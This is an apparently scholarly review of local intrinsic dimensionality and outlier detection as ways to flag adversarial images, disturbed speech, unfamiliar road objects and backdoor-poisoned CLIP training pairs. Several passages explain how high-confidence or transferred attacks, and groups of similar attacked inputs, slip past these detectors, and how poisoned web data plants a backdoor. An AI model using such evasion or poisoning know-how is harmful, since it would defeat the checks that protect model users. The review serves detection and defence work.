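$$\text{LID}(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r \cdot F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

For small $\epsilon$, the numerator is close to $\epsilon\, r F'(r)/F(r)$ and the denominator is close to $\epsilon$, so their ratio is close to the expression on the right. If $F(r) = c\,r^m$, then $F'(r) = c\,m\,r^{m-1}$ and the LID is $m$ at every radius. The constant $c$, which is larger where the data are denser, cancels out. The input's LID is the limit of the LID at radius $r$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. On real data it is rarely a whole number.

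### Estimating LID from nearest neighbours

Nobody knows $F$ for real images, so researchers estimate the LID from the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ between the input and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a reference sample. If $F$ follows a power law out to $r_k$, a neighbour inside that radius lies within distance $r$ with probability $(r/r_k)^m$. The expected value of $\ln(r_k/r_i)$ is then $1/m$, so averaging these logarithms and inverting the result gives an estimate of $m$:

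$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

This is a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the value of $m$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Ma and colleagues adopted it from earlier work by Amsaleg and colleagues. Here it is for two inputs with four neighbours each:

| Distances | Logarithms of $r_i/r_4$ | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
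| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.2, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.223, −0.105, −0.051, 0 | −0.095 | 10.5 |

A point's LID is high when most of its neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, because points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball lie mostly near its surface. Half the volume of a ten-dimensional ball lies beyond 93 per cent of its radius. For the area of a disc, the figure is 71 per cent.

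The LID depends only on the ratios of the distances. Shrinking the bunched distances to 2.19, 2.47, 2.60 and 2.74 leaves the LID at 10.5 and brings their average down to 2.5, the same as the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A density measure based on the average distance would be the same for both inputs. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a normal and an attacked point have the same values on three density measures. Both have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, a mean neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, but the LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the attacked one. They constructed the example to make this point, so it shows only that density can fail to distinguish an attacked point from a normal one.

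Four neighbours are too few in practice. Even if the power law holds exactly, the standard error of the estimate is roughly the LID divided by $\sqrt{k}$, which is 50 per cent of the LID with 4 neighbours, 22 per cent with 20 and 10 per cent with 100. Using more neighbours reduces this error but includes points further from the input, where the data may follow a different pattern. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) states that neighbour-based estimators work well on low-dimensional data but poorly on high-dimensional data.

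Some researchers leave out the last logarithm, which is always zero, and divide by $k-1$. The two inputs in the table would then have LIDs of 1.3 and 7.9. With 20 neighbours the difference is only 5 per cent. The choice of $k$, layer and reference sample also affects the result, so LIDs from different papers may not be comparable.

### Why an attack should raise LID

Suppose normal images lie on several low-dimensional surfaces. Most of a normal image's nearest neighbours are on its own surface, so its LID is close to that surface's dimension. An attacker can change every pixel without keeping to the ways real photographs vary, so the attacked image probably ends up slightly off the surface. Ma and colleagues argue that its neighbours then come from more than one surface. Some are still on the original surface because the image has barely moved, but if nearly all of them were, the attack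 would probably have failed. Points from several surfaces together span more dimensions than points from any single surface, which raises the LID estimate.

Moving a point off a surface can raise its LID estimate even when all its neighbours lie on that surface. For example, a point on a straight line with neighbours 1, 2, 3 and 4 units away along it has an LID of 1.7. If the point moves 4 units off the line at right angles, the distances become 4.12, 4.47, 5 and 5.66 by Pythagoras's theorem, and the LID rises to 5.9. The LID rises because the move lengthens the short distances most, which makes the distances closer in length. The calculation uses only these distances, so an input that is damaged or merely unusual could also have a high LID.

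### The tests by Ma and colleagues

Ma and colleagues trained one network each for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They discarded the test images that the network misclassified, then used 80 per cent of the rest to train their detector and 20 per cent to test it. They divided the images into random minibatches of 100. For each minibatch they made an attacked copy and a copy with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. They estimated the LID of every normal, noisy and attacked image from its $k$ nearest neighbours among the 100 normal ones, setting $k$ to 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 30 for SVHN.

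They repeated the estimate at every layer of the network, measuring distances between activations. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by their count, so each image produced 26 LID values. They trained a logistic regression to combine these values into one number that separates attacked images from normal and noisy ones. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for this detector and for similar ones that use density, dropout uncertainty or both.

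| Attack | Density | Dropout | Density and dropout | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.649 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| Many steps, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.684 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| Many steps, continued well past the first wrong answer | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Selected pixels (JSMA) | 0.858 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.959 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.989 |

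The LID detector had the highest AUC for all five attacks on all three data sets. Its lead was not always large, although Ma and colleagues describe it that way. On CIFAR-10, LID beat dropout by less than one point for the attack that stopped at the first wrong answer. Its lead was largest for the single-step attack, where it beat the best of the other detectors by 11 to 14 points on the three data sets. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues considered the most effective at the time, LID reached an AUC of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.976 on SVHN, while density and dropout together reached 0.954 and 0.907.

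On CIFAR-10, LID hardly separated images attacked with the Carlini and Wagner method from the others at the input or in the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. It began to separate them in the later, fully connected layers and did so best at the softmax layer, whose activations are the prediction scores. At that layer, the noisy images had nearly the same LIDs as the normal ones, which suggests that the network is more robust to random noise than to an attack.

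With ten classes, a minibatch of 100 contains only about ten images of each. The 20 nearest neighbours of a normal frog photograph must therefore include other classes, although the argument about surfaces assumes that most are frogs. An attack can still raise the LID by moving the photograph away from the other frogs. Suppose the photograph has ten frogs at distance 1 and ten other images at distance 5, which gives an LID of 1.2. If an attack moves the frogs to distance 4 and leaves the others at 5, the LID rises to 9.0. In samples this small, a high LID may mean only that the image is not close to any class. Ma and colleagues found that minibatches of 1,000 improved detection further, so the effect does not seem to depend on small samples.

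### What the detector owed to labels and clean data

The LID formula needs no labels, but the detector was trained on attack labels to learn how much weight to give each layer. Ma and colleagues also used those labels to choose $k$, taking the value with the highest average AUC across the attacks. The AUC figures therefore do not measure how well LID would work in a search without attack labels, where someone would have to choose a layer and a $k$ without knowing which worked best.

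Some evidence suggests that a detector need not be trained on every kind of attack. Ma and colleagues trained an LID detector on only the single-step attack and tested it on the other four. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.823 for the attack that stopped early and between 0.899 and 0.933 for the other three. A dropout detector trained in the same way had an AUC of 0.027 on the continued attack, because it was trained to associate attacks with high uncertainty and these images had low uncertainty. LID shifted in the same direction for all five attacks, which would help someone who could only rank inputs from high to low, although the LID detector tested here still relied on labels for one kind of attack.

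The reference sample was clean as well. In a stream of unlabelled inputs, the neighbours of an attacked image may include other attacked images, which can hide it. The input with neighbours at 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 has an LID of 10.5. If the reference sample also contains a second attacked image only 0.4 away, the four nearest distances become 0.4, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8, and the LID drops to 1.6, lower than that of the normal input in the same example. With 20 neighbours instead of 4, one such image would still roughly halve the estimate. An attacker who sends many variants of one picture would create this situation unintentionally.

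The test data were also favourable to LID. One image in three had been attacked, a far higher share than most classifiers would receive in use. Ma and colleagues had removed every image that the network misclassified without an attack, so their results don't show whether LID finds ordinary confident errors.

### Stronger attacks and attacks from another network

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested the detector on attacks that Ma and colleagues had not tried. The Carlini and Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which fixes how far the wrong class's logit must exceed all the others before the attack counts as finished. Ma and colleagues had used a setting of 0, which only requires the wrong class to have the highest logit. With two classes, a lead of 10 means a prediction score above 0.9999.

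Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images at five settings, using the CIFAR-10 network that Ma and colleagues had released. They trained a separate detector for each setting on attacks made at that setting, then trained another on a mixture of all five.

| Confidence setting | AUC, same setting in training | Attacks detected (%), same setting in training | Attacks detected (%), mixed settings in training |
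|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89.2 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40.4 | 41.7 |

The detection rate fell by more than half as the setting rose, even though each detector had trained on the same attack it faced. Training on the mixture halved detection at setting 0 and barely improved it at other settings, so the 89 per cent depended on knowing the attacker's setting in advance. The AUC, which unlike the detection rate does not depend on the detector's threshold, fell less steeply and stayed well above chance.

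Whether LID reveals an attack seems to depend on how the attack reaches the wrong class as well as how far it goes. A strong attack may carry an image deep into the wrong class, where all its neighbours lie on one surface and the LID is low again. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the continued attack in the tests by Ma and colleagues also drives images far past the boundary, and the LID detector detected it almost perfectly.

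Detection also depended on the type of attack, even at setting 0. Lu and colleagues tried the elastic-net attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so tends to change fewer pixels. When trained and tested on this attack, the detector found 43 or 65 per cent of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, depending on how the attack picked its final image.

A second experiment used attacked images made with a different network from the one with the detector. An attacker with no access to the target network would have to work this way. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged between 1 and 23 per cent of these images, but most of the images had failed as attacks. In the case with 1 per cent detection, the target network still classified 96 per cent of the images correctly, so missing them did little harm. The handwritten digits of MNIST are a fairer test. At the highest confidence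 setting, the transferred elastic-net attacks reduced the target's accuracy to below 2 per cent, and the detector caught only 31 per cent of them.

Lu and colleagues note that other researchers had already bypassed the detector with high-confidence attacks. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks against image transformers, similarly judges that earlier detectors, including LID, generalise poorly.

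### Models that combine images and text

LID has nevertheless stayed in use. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still lists it among the methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies the same definition to prompts written to mislead a language model, and notes that the choice of representation and neighbourhood directly affects how well the method separates attacked prompts from clean ones.

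Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied the idea to vision-language models, which place images and texts in a common space so that a photograph lies close to a fitting caption. They compared LID with simpler measures, including the mean distance to the nearest neighbours. On CLIP, the best known of these models, both detected attacked inputs almost perfectly. When they used ImageNet photographs to attack the version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, LID had an AUC of 0.993 and mean distance had an AUC of 0.997.

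The measures gave different results on ALBEF, a model that also merges image and text into a joint representation. The table shows the AUC for two attacks that alter only the image. One is designed to distort the image's own representation, and the other to distort the joint one. The model matches images with texts from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Data | Target of the attack | LID | Mean distance |
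|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Image representation | 0.919 | 0.986 |
| ImageNet | Joint representation | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Flickr30k | Image representation | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Flickr30k | Joint representation | 0.743 | 0.548 |

Mean distance did better when the attack aimed at the image representation and was little better than guessing when the attack aimed at the joint one. But Hasanebrahimi and colleagues computed mean distance only at the output of the image part, while they computed LID at many layers, including those of the joint representation. LID may have done better on joint attacks because it was computed at the layers where the damage occurred, so the results don't show that it is the better measure for such attacks.

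Their theory also fits distance better than spacing. They prove that an attacked image is farther, on average, from a random clean image than its original was, if clean images lie within some distance $\alpha$ of their manifold and attacked ones lie more than $3\alpha$ away from it. Doubling all of an image's distances would satisfy this theorem without changing its LID, so a link to LID needs further assumptions, which they add separately. Their LID estimate for CLIP was also hardly local, because it used the 100 nearest neighbours from a reference sample of 128.

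Hasanebrahimi and colleagues write that their method works "without labeled data". LID and mean distance used no class labels, but they did use labels marking images as clean or attacked. The LID values went into a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images, and the threshold for mean distance came from a mixture of the two. The reference sample contained only clean images.

### Attacks and ordinary noise in speech

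Noise can change LID in speech models, although the image tests by Ma and colleagues suggested that it has no effect. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) examined WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two models that learn from recordings without transcripts. They added either an attack or an ordinary disturbance (random noise, crowd babble or a second speaker) to 918 short utterances. One attack was designed to change the model's internal representation as much as possible, and the other to cause transcription errors.

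They matched attacks and disturbances by loudness. At 0 decibels the disturbance is as strong as the speech, and at 20 decibels it has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. Random noise was an exception because they capped its strength, so it stayed faint throughout. The table shows how much each change raised the LID of wav2vec 2.0, averaged over its layers, and how many extra transcription errors it caused per spoken word.

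| Change to the recording | LID, 0 dB | Errors, 0 dB | LID, 20 dB | Errors, 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the representation | +10.1 | +0.96 | +2.7 | +0.51 |
| Attack on the transcription | +6.2 | +0.76 | +1.4 | +0.05 |
| Babble | +7.5 | +0.72 | +1.4 | +0.01 |
| Second speaker | +5.8 | +1.00 | +2.7 | +0.10 |
| Random noise | +1.4 | +0.04 | +1.0 | +0.01 |

Babble at 0 decibels raised the LID more than the attack on the transcription did, and a second speaker at 20 decibels raised it as much as the stronger attack, the one on the representation. A high LID in this model therefore indicates that something has disturbed the recording, but the disturbance may have come from an attacker or a noisy room. This is a weakness for a security team, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which transcripts to distrust, since the loud disturbances also ruined the transcription.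 Even so, the LID matches errors only loosely, since the attack on the representation caused five times as many extra errors as the second speaker at 20 decibels.

These comparisons also depend on $k$. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues chose it separately for each kind of disturbance, partly by how much it raised the LID. When they fixed $k$ at 50, the attack on the transcription raised the LID by 9.6 at 0 decibels and babble raised it by 5.9, which reverses their order. Choosing $k$ by the size of the rise requires knowing which recordings are disturbed, and this is unknown at the start of a search without labels.

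A separate logistic regression for each loudness, trained on the LIDs of the model's 12 layers, distinguished attacks from noise. The AUC ranged from 1.00 for loud attacks to 0.78 for the faintest, many of which no longer harmed the transcription. The method needs no transcripts, but the regressions were trained on recordings labelled as attacked or merely noisy. The attacks stood out most in the early layers, whereas Ma and colleagues had found their signal in the last ones. The models process different kinds of data and were trained differently, but nobody has isolated the reason, so someone without attack labels would have no safe rule for choosing a layer.

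### Unfamiliar objects in road scenes

LID can also help find inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses it to look for unexpected objects in street photographs, such as an animal or lost cargo on the road. The classifier assigns a class to every pixel. Computing neighbours for millions of pixels would take too long, so *SupLID* groups adjacent, similar pixels into patches and compares each patch with a small reference sample. The sample contains the 400 training patches with the lowest LID from each of 19 classes, on the assumption that a low LID marks a typical example.

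Udayangani and colleagues tested the method on five collections of road images. LID alone had an average AUC of 0.809, lower than the 0.884 of the energy score, a measure of confidence computed from the logits. They then multiplied the two, after rescaling the reference patches by their own LIDs so that familiar patches would score high on both measures. The product had an average AUC of 0.916, compared with 0.897 when they replaced LID with the mean distance to the nearest neighbours. On average, then, spacing added information that neither confidence nor distance supplied. But on real photographs of lost objects from the Fishyscapes collection, the AUC fell from 0.937 with energy alone to 0.921 with the product.

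SupLID can compute its score without examples of unexpected objects or retraining the classifier, but it needs the training images' class labels to build the reference sample. It is the closest of the methods described here to a search without labels, and its results suggest that LID works better as a correction to the prediction scores than as a replacement for them. However, unexpected objects are different from attacks, and Udayangani and colleagues did not test SupLID on attacked images.

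### Lower dimension in the gradients

In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) report the opposite result, that a set of gradients from attacked images has a lower dimension than a set from normal ones. They used gradients of the network's loss, rather than images or activations. Each gradient lists how the network's weights should change to make its answer for an image more correct. They argue that an attacked image sits in a steep, narrow part of the loss, which forces its gradients into fewer directions.

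This does not contradict Ma and colleagues, who studied how an attacked image is placed among normal ones. The hypothesis in *GradID* instead concerns how the gradients of many attacked images are placed relative to each other. To test a single image, Razmjoo and colleagues add its gradient to a set of gradients from clean images and flag the image if the set's dimension becomes either unusually low or high.

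They detected between 92.7 and 100 per cent of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and between 85.4 and 95.3 per cent on COCO photographs. The limits were the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for 1,000 clean images, so about one clean image in five should fall outside them. If one image in a hundred were attacked, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

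The labels are a more serious problem. The limits come from clean data, so testing single images takes no attack labels, although a version for whole batches sets its threshold with attacked examples. But the loss compares the network's scores with the true class, and the published procedure accordingly takes the true class of the tested image as an input. In the last layer, which they used for single images, the gradient for the weight between activation $h_j$ and class $k$ is

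$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = (p_k - y_k)\,h_j ,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a frog photograph that the network correctly scores 0.99 as a frog, the factor $p_k - y_k$ is −0.01 for "frog" and 0.01 for "bird". For the attacked frog with a "bird" score of 0.97, it is −0.97 and 0.97, so with activations of similar size the gradient is about 97 times as long. The detector may be picking up little more than the fact that the answer is wrong, and anyone who knows the true class can see that by comparing it with the answer. Using the predicted class in the formula instead would remove the need for a label, but it would shrink the attacked frog's factors to 0.03 and −0.03, and most of the contrast with the correctly classified frog would disappear.

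## How can a few odd inputs be found among many ordinary ones?

A search without labels produces one or more numbers for each input, such as its prediction score and its LID, and someone then has to decide which inputs are odd enough to flag. Newen and Müller reject using a clustering method, which sorts points into groups by similarity, to split the inputs into a reliable group and an unreliable one. A good model is right about most of its inputs, so the uncertain and attacked ones are too few to form one of the two groups.

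### Why two clusters are not enough

The best-known clustering method, k-means, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose 500 frog photographs lie at 0 on a line, 500 bird photographs lie at 4, and 10 odd inputs lie at 12. Two centres could sensibly divide these points in two ways.

| Division | Sum of squared distances |
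|---|---|
| Frogs and birds together, odd inputs alone | 4,000 |
| Frogs alone, birds and odd inputs together | 627 |

k-means chooses the second division, which splits the ordinary data and hides the odd inputs among the birds. The first has a high sum because 1,000 ordinary photographs are each 2 units from their shared centre. There would have to be at least 72 odd inputs before k-means gave them their own group. Asking for three groups solves the problem here, but nobody knows how many groups a real set of images forms, and odd inputs that lie in different directions would each need a separate group.

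Outlier detection gives each point an outlier score, which measures how poorly the point fits the data around it, without dividing the data into groups. The points with the highest scores are the candidates. Newen and Müller adopt the statistician Douglas Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An attack is such a mechanism, but an unusual, harmless photograph may raise the same suspicion.

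### Distance and isolation

The simplest outlier score is the distance from a point $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, written $k\text{-dist}(q)$. Using only the nearest neighbour is risky because two odd inputs that lie close together would both look ordinary.

Isolation forest (2008) instead measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this within each part to form a tree in which every point is alone. It builds many trees, usually from small random samples, and averages the number of cuts each point needed. If nine points lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth lies at 10, the first cut isolates the tenth point nine times out of ten, while the others usually need several cuts.

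A single threshold on $k\text{-dist}$ works poorly when some parts of the data are more crowded than others. Suppose points in a tight cluster have a $k\text{-dist}$ of about 1 and points in a looser cluster have one of about 5. A point just outside the tight cluster, with a $k\text{-dist}$ of 3, is unusual for its surroundings but has a lower $k\text{-dist}$ than every ordinary point in the loose cluster. Researchers call such a point a local outlier, and they call a point far from all the data a global outlier.

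### Comparing a point with its neighbours

The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation. The reachability distance from a point $p$ to its neighbour $s$ is the larger of $k\text{-dist}(s)$ and the ordinary distance between the two points. This keeps a few very short distances from dominating the result. The local density of $p$ is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The LOF of $p$ is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of $p$.

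The simplified version, SLOF, skips the reachability distances and uses $1/k\text{-dist}$ as the density:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. A score near 1 means that $q$ is about as crowded as its neighbours. In the example with two clusters, the point outside the tight cluster now ranks above an ordinary point in the loose cluster, with an SLOF of 3/1 = 3 against 5/5 = 1.

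### Correcting for dimension

SLOF treats a distance ratio as if it were a density ratio, which is only correct on a line. Because volume grows with $r^m$ in $m$ dimensions, a radius 1.5 times as large spreads the same number of neighbours $1.5^m$ times as thinly. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO, corrects for this by raising each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)}$$

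DAO is the same as SLOF if the LID is 1 everywhere. If the $k\text{-dist}$ of $q$ is 1.5 times that of every neighbour, the SLOF of $q$ is 1.5 whatever the dimension. But its DAO score is $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$ when the neighbours have an LID of 10.

The correction matters most when LID varies across the data. A second point with a distance ratio of 3 and neighbours with an LID of 2 has an SLOF of 3 and a DAO score of 9. SLOF ranks it above the first point, but DAO ranks it below. If all the neighbours had the same LID and the same $k\text{-dist}$, DAO would be a power of SLOF, so the two rankings would be identical.

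Anderberg and colleagues tested this on 480 artificial data sets, each with two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster had 8 dimensions and the other had between 2 and 32. They marked roughly the outermost 5 per cent of each cluster as outliers. When both clusters had 8 dimensions, DAO, SLOF, LOF and $k\text{-dist}$ did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, SLOF, LOF and $k\text{-dist}$ did worse than DAO. $k\text{-dist}$ did worst, losing almost 0.01 of AUC relative to DAO for each dimension of difference, because distances are longer in the higher-dimensional cluster, so its ordinary points look like outliers.

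On 393 real data sets, DAO had the best average rank, and its lead tended to be larger where LID varied more. The correlation was weak, at 0.34 for the lead over SLOF and 0.14 for the lead over $k\text{-dist}$. For every method and data set, Anderberg and colleagues also reported the $k$ between 5 and 100 that gave the highest AUC, but choosing that $k$ requires labels.

The LID estimate can also be less accurate when outliers are rare. Anderberg and colleagues got good results with DAO when they estimated LID by maximum likelihood from neighbour distances. When they used an estimator that trains a neural network to model the data's density, DAO did worse than SLOF and LOF on some of the artificial data. They suspect that such a network learns mainly from the ordinary majority and so gives poor estimates near outliers.

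### Clusters that leave points out

Clustering can still be useful if the method is allowed to leave points out of every cluster. HDBSCAN does this, and it doesn't need the number of clusters to be fixed in advance. *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles* (Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The user chooses a number of points, $min_{pts}$. A point's core distance is the smallest radius around it that contains $min_{pts}$ points, counting the point itself. HDBSCAN replaces the distance between two points with their mutual reachability distance, which is the largest of the ordinary distance and the two core distances. For example, two points 1 unit apart with core distances of 2 and 5 have a mutual reachability distance of 5.

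This pushes points in sparse areas away from everything else. The program links all the points into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then removes the links one by one, longest first. The tree splits into smaller and smaller pieces, which form a hierarchy of clusters from sparse to dense. If a piece has fewer points than the minimum cluster size, the program treats its points as noise.

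For example, suppose nine points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, with $min_{pts}$ and the minimum cluster size both set to 2. The longest link, of length 17, joins 13 to 30, and removing it leaves 30 alone as noise. The next longest link, of length 7, joins 3 to 10, and removing it leaves two clusters of four points. The remaining links all have length 1, so removing links of that length dissolves both clusters.

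The last step is to choose which clusters in the hierarchy to report. HDBSCAN selects the set of clusters with the greatest total stability in which no cluster lies inside another (*Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method*, 2025, on students' physics essays). A cluster is stable if it keeps many points over a wide range of radii. In the example, HDBSCAN would report the two groups of four.

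HDBSCAN also gives every point an outlier score, called GLOSH, which can be written as

$$\text{GLOSH}(x) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon_{\max}(x)}{\epsilon(x)} .$$

As the radius grows, the point $x$ first joins a cluster at radius $\epsilon(x)$, but the densest part of that cluster already exists at the smaller radius $\epsilon_{\max}(x)$. The point at 30 joins at $\epsilon(x) = 17$, and the densest points of its cluster have a core distance of 1, so $\epsilon_{\max}(x) = 1$ and the score is 1 − 1/17 = 0.94. The other eight points score 0. Because GLOSH compares each point with the cluster it joins, it can detect both local and global outliers.

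Newen and Müller chose HDBSCAN because of this score and because the only input it needs is the minimum cluster size. The widely used software sets $min_{pts}$ to the same value by default. However, that value determines which odd inputs the method can find.

### When odd inputs come in groups

Odd inputs can come in groups. An attacker may send many variants of one picture, or a classifier may make the same mistake on many similar photographs. If we add a tenth point at 30.2 to the nine on the line, HDBSCAN with both settings at 2 puts 30 and 30.2 in a cluster and gives both an outlier score of 0. With both settings at 3, the pair is too small to be a cluster, and the two points again score about 0.94.

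The other detectors have the same weakness. Suppose $k$ is 16, ordinary points have a $k\text{-dist}$ of 1, and a group of odd inputs, at most 0.5 apart from each other, lies 10 units from the nearest ordinary points. Each member's scores depend on the size of the group.

| Size of the group | $k\text{-dist}$ | SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 1 |

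In a group of 17, the 16 nearest neighbours of each member are the other members, so the group looks more ordinary than the ordinary data. SLOF begins to fail with smaller groups. In a group of 16, 15 of each member's 16 nearest neighbours are in the group and have an equally large $k\text{-dist}$, so most of the ratios are 1.

A larger $k$ makes such groups easier to detect again but makes local outliers harder to detect. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of artificial outliers to real data: small groups, which they call clumps, placed far from the ordinary points, and local outliers scattered close to the ordinary points. The table gives the results on PIMA, a set of medical records. Each number is the share of true outliers among the $n$ highest-scoring points, where $n$ is the number of true outliers.

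| $k$ or $min_{pts}$ | Clumps: GLOSH | Clumps: $k\text{-dist}$ | Clumps: LOF | Local: GLOSH | Local: $k\text{-dist}$ | Local: LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

No single setting was best for both clumped and local outliers. GLOSH missed nearly all the clumped outliers at a setting of 10 and found all of them at 25, but its result for local outliers dropped from 0.86 to 0.68. LOF needed 100 neighbours to find the clumps at all.

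Ghosh and colleagues propose a way to choose $min_{pts}$ without labels. Their program computes the GLOSH scores for every value from 2 to 100, sorts each set of scores, and measures how well each sorted list correlates with the next. The lists change a lot between low values, and the program picks the value at which they become stable. On PIMA, this gave 1 for clumps and 0.86 for local outliers, the best GLOSH could do at any setting. It did worse on local outliers in the STAMPS data set, reaching 0.35 when the best setting would have reached 0.57.

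They also set the threshold without labels. They plot the scores in ascending order, find the bend where the scores begin to climb steeply, and extend a straight line through the scores before the bend to estimate how high an ordinary point could score. With clumps in PIMA, cutting at the bend found every outlier with a precision of about 0.44. Using the extended line raised precision to about 0.92 and still found every outlier. For local outliers in a set of banana-shaped clusters, though, it lowered recall from 0.92 to 0.53.

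These outliers were built to lie apart from the ordinary data. Ghosh and colleagues also tried 15 real data sets in which the "outliers" were members of a class that earlier researchers had thinned out. On one of these, VERTEBRAL, five detectors were tested, and at most 10 per cent of each one's top-ranked points were true outliers, even at the best settings. An input can belong to a different class, or be misclassified, and still lie in the middle of ordinary data. Outlier detection can't find such inputs unless the features it uses set them apart, so the choice of features matters as much as the choice of detector.

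### Poisoned pictures among millions

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested outlier detectors on a much larger search. CLIP learns from pictures and captions collected from the web, so an attacker can plant poisoned pairs among them, such as pictures that carry the same small mark and have captions naming a class the attacker chose. The trained model then assigns that class to other pictures with the mark. This is called a backdoor. Unlike with an adversarial example, the attacker changes the training data, and poisoning 0.01 per cent of the pairs can be enough.

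Huang and colleagues used CC3M, a web collection from which they could still download 2.3 million image-caption pairs. They poisoned between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the pairs in ten ways, trained CLIP on the result, and took every picture's representation from the trained model. They compared each picture with the other pictures and the captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with $k$ set to 16. They gave the detectors no information about which pairs were poisoned.

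The table gives each detector's AUC on two kinds of attack against two versions of CLIP, one built on ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and the other on ViT (an image transformer). In the second kind of attack, the mark appears only on pictures whose captions already name the chosen class. The first three detectors were designed specifically to find poisoned data.

| Detector | ResNet-50, mark and new caption | ResNet-50, mark only | ViT, mark and new caption | ViT, mark only |
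|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.279 | 0.635 | 0.292 | 0.578 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.972 | 0.487 | 0.084 | 0.503 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.834 | 0.469 | 0.859 | 0.442 |
| LID | 0.993 | 0.882 | 0.454 | 0.703 |
| Isolation forest | 0.997 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.547 |
| $k\text{-dist}$ | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.985 | 0.692 |
| SLOF | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.715 |
| DAO | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.708 |

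The poisoning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. $k\text{-dist}$, SLOF and DAO had an AUC of at least 0.967 for all ten attacks on ResNet-50. They did worse on ViT, although the attack that gave their lowest AUCs succeeded on only 19 per cent of test images. Huang and colleagues suggest screening the data with a ResNet-50 model and then training any model on the remaining data.

DAO did no better than SLOF in these tests, although it has the better theory. The two differed by at most 0.0004 on ResNet-50. On ViT, plain $k\text{-dist}$ beat both for five of the ten attacks.

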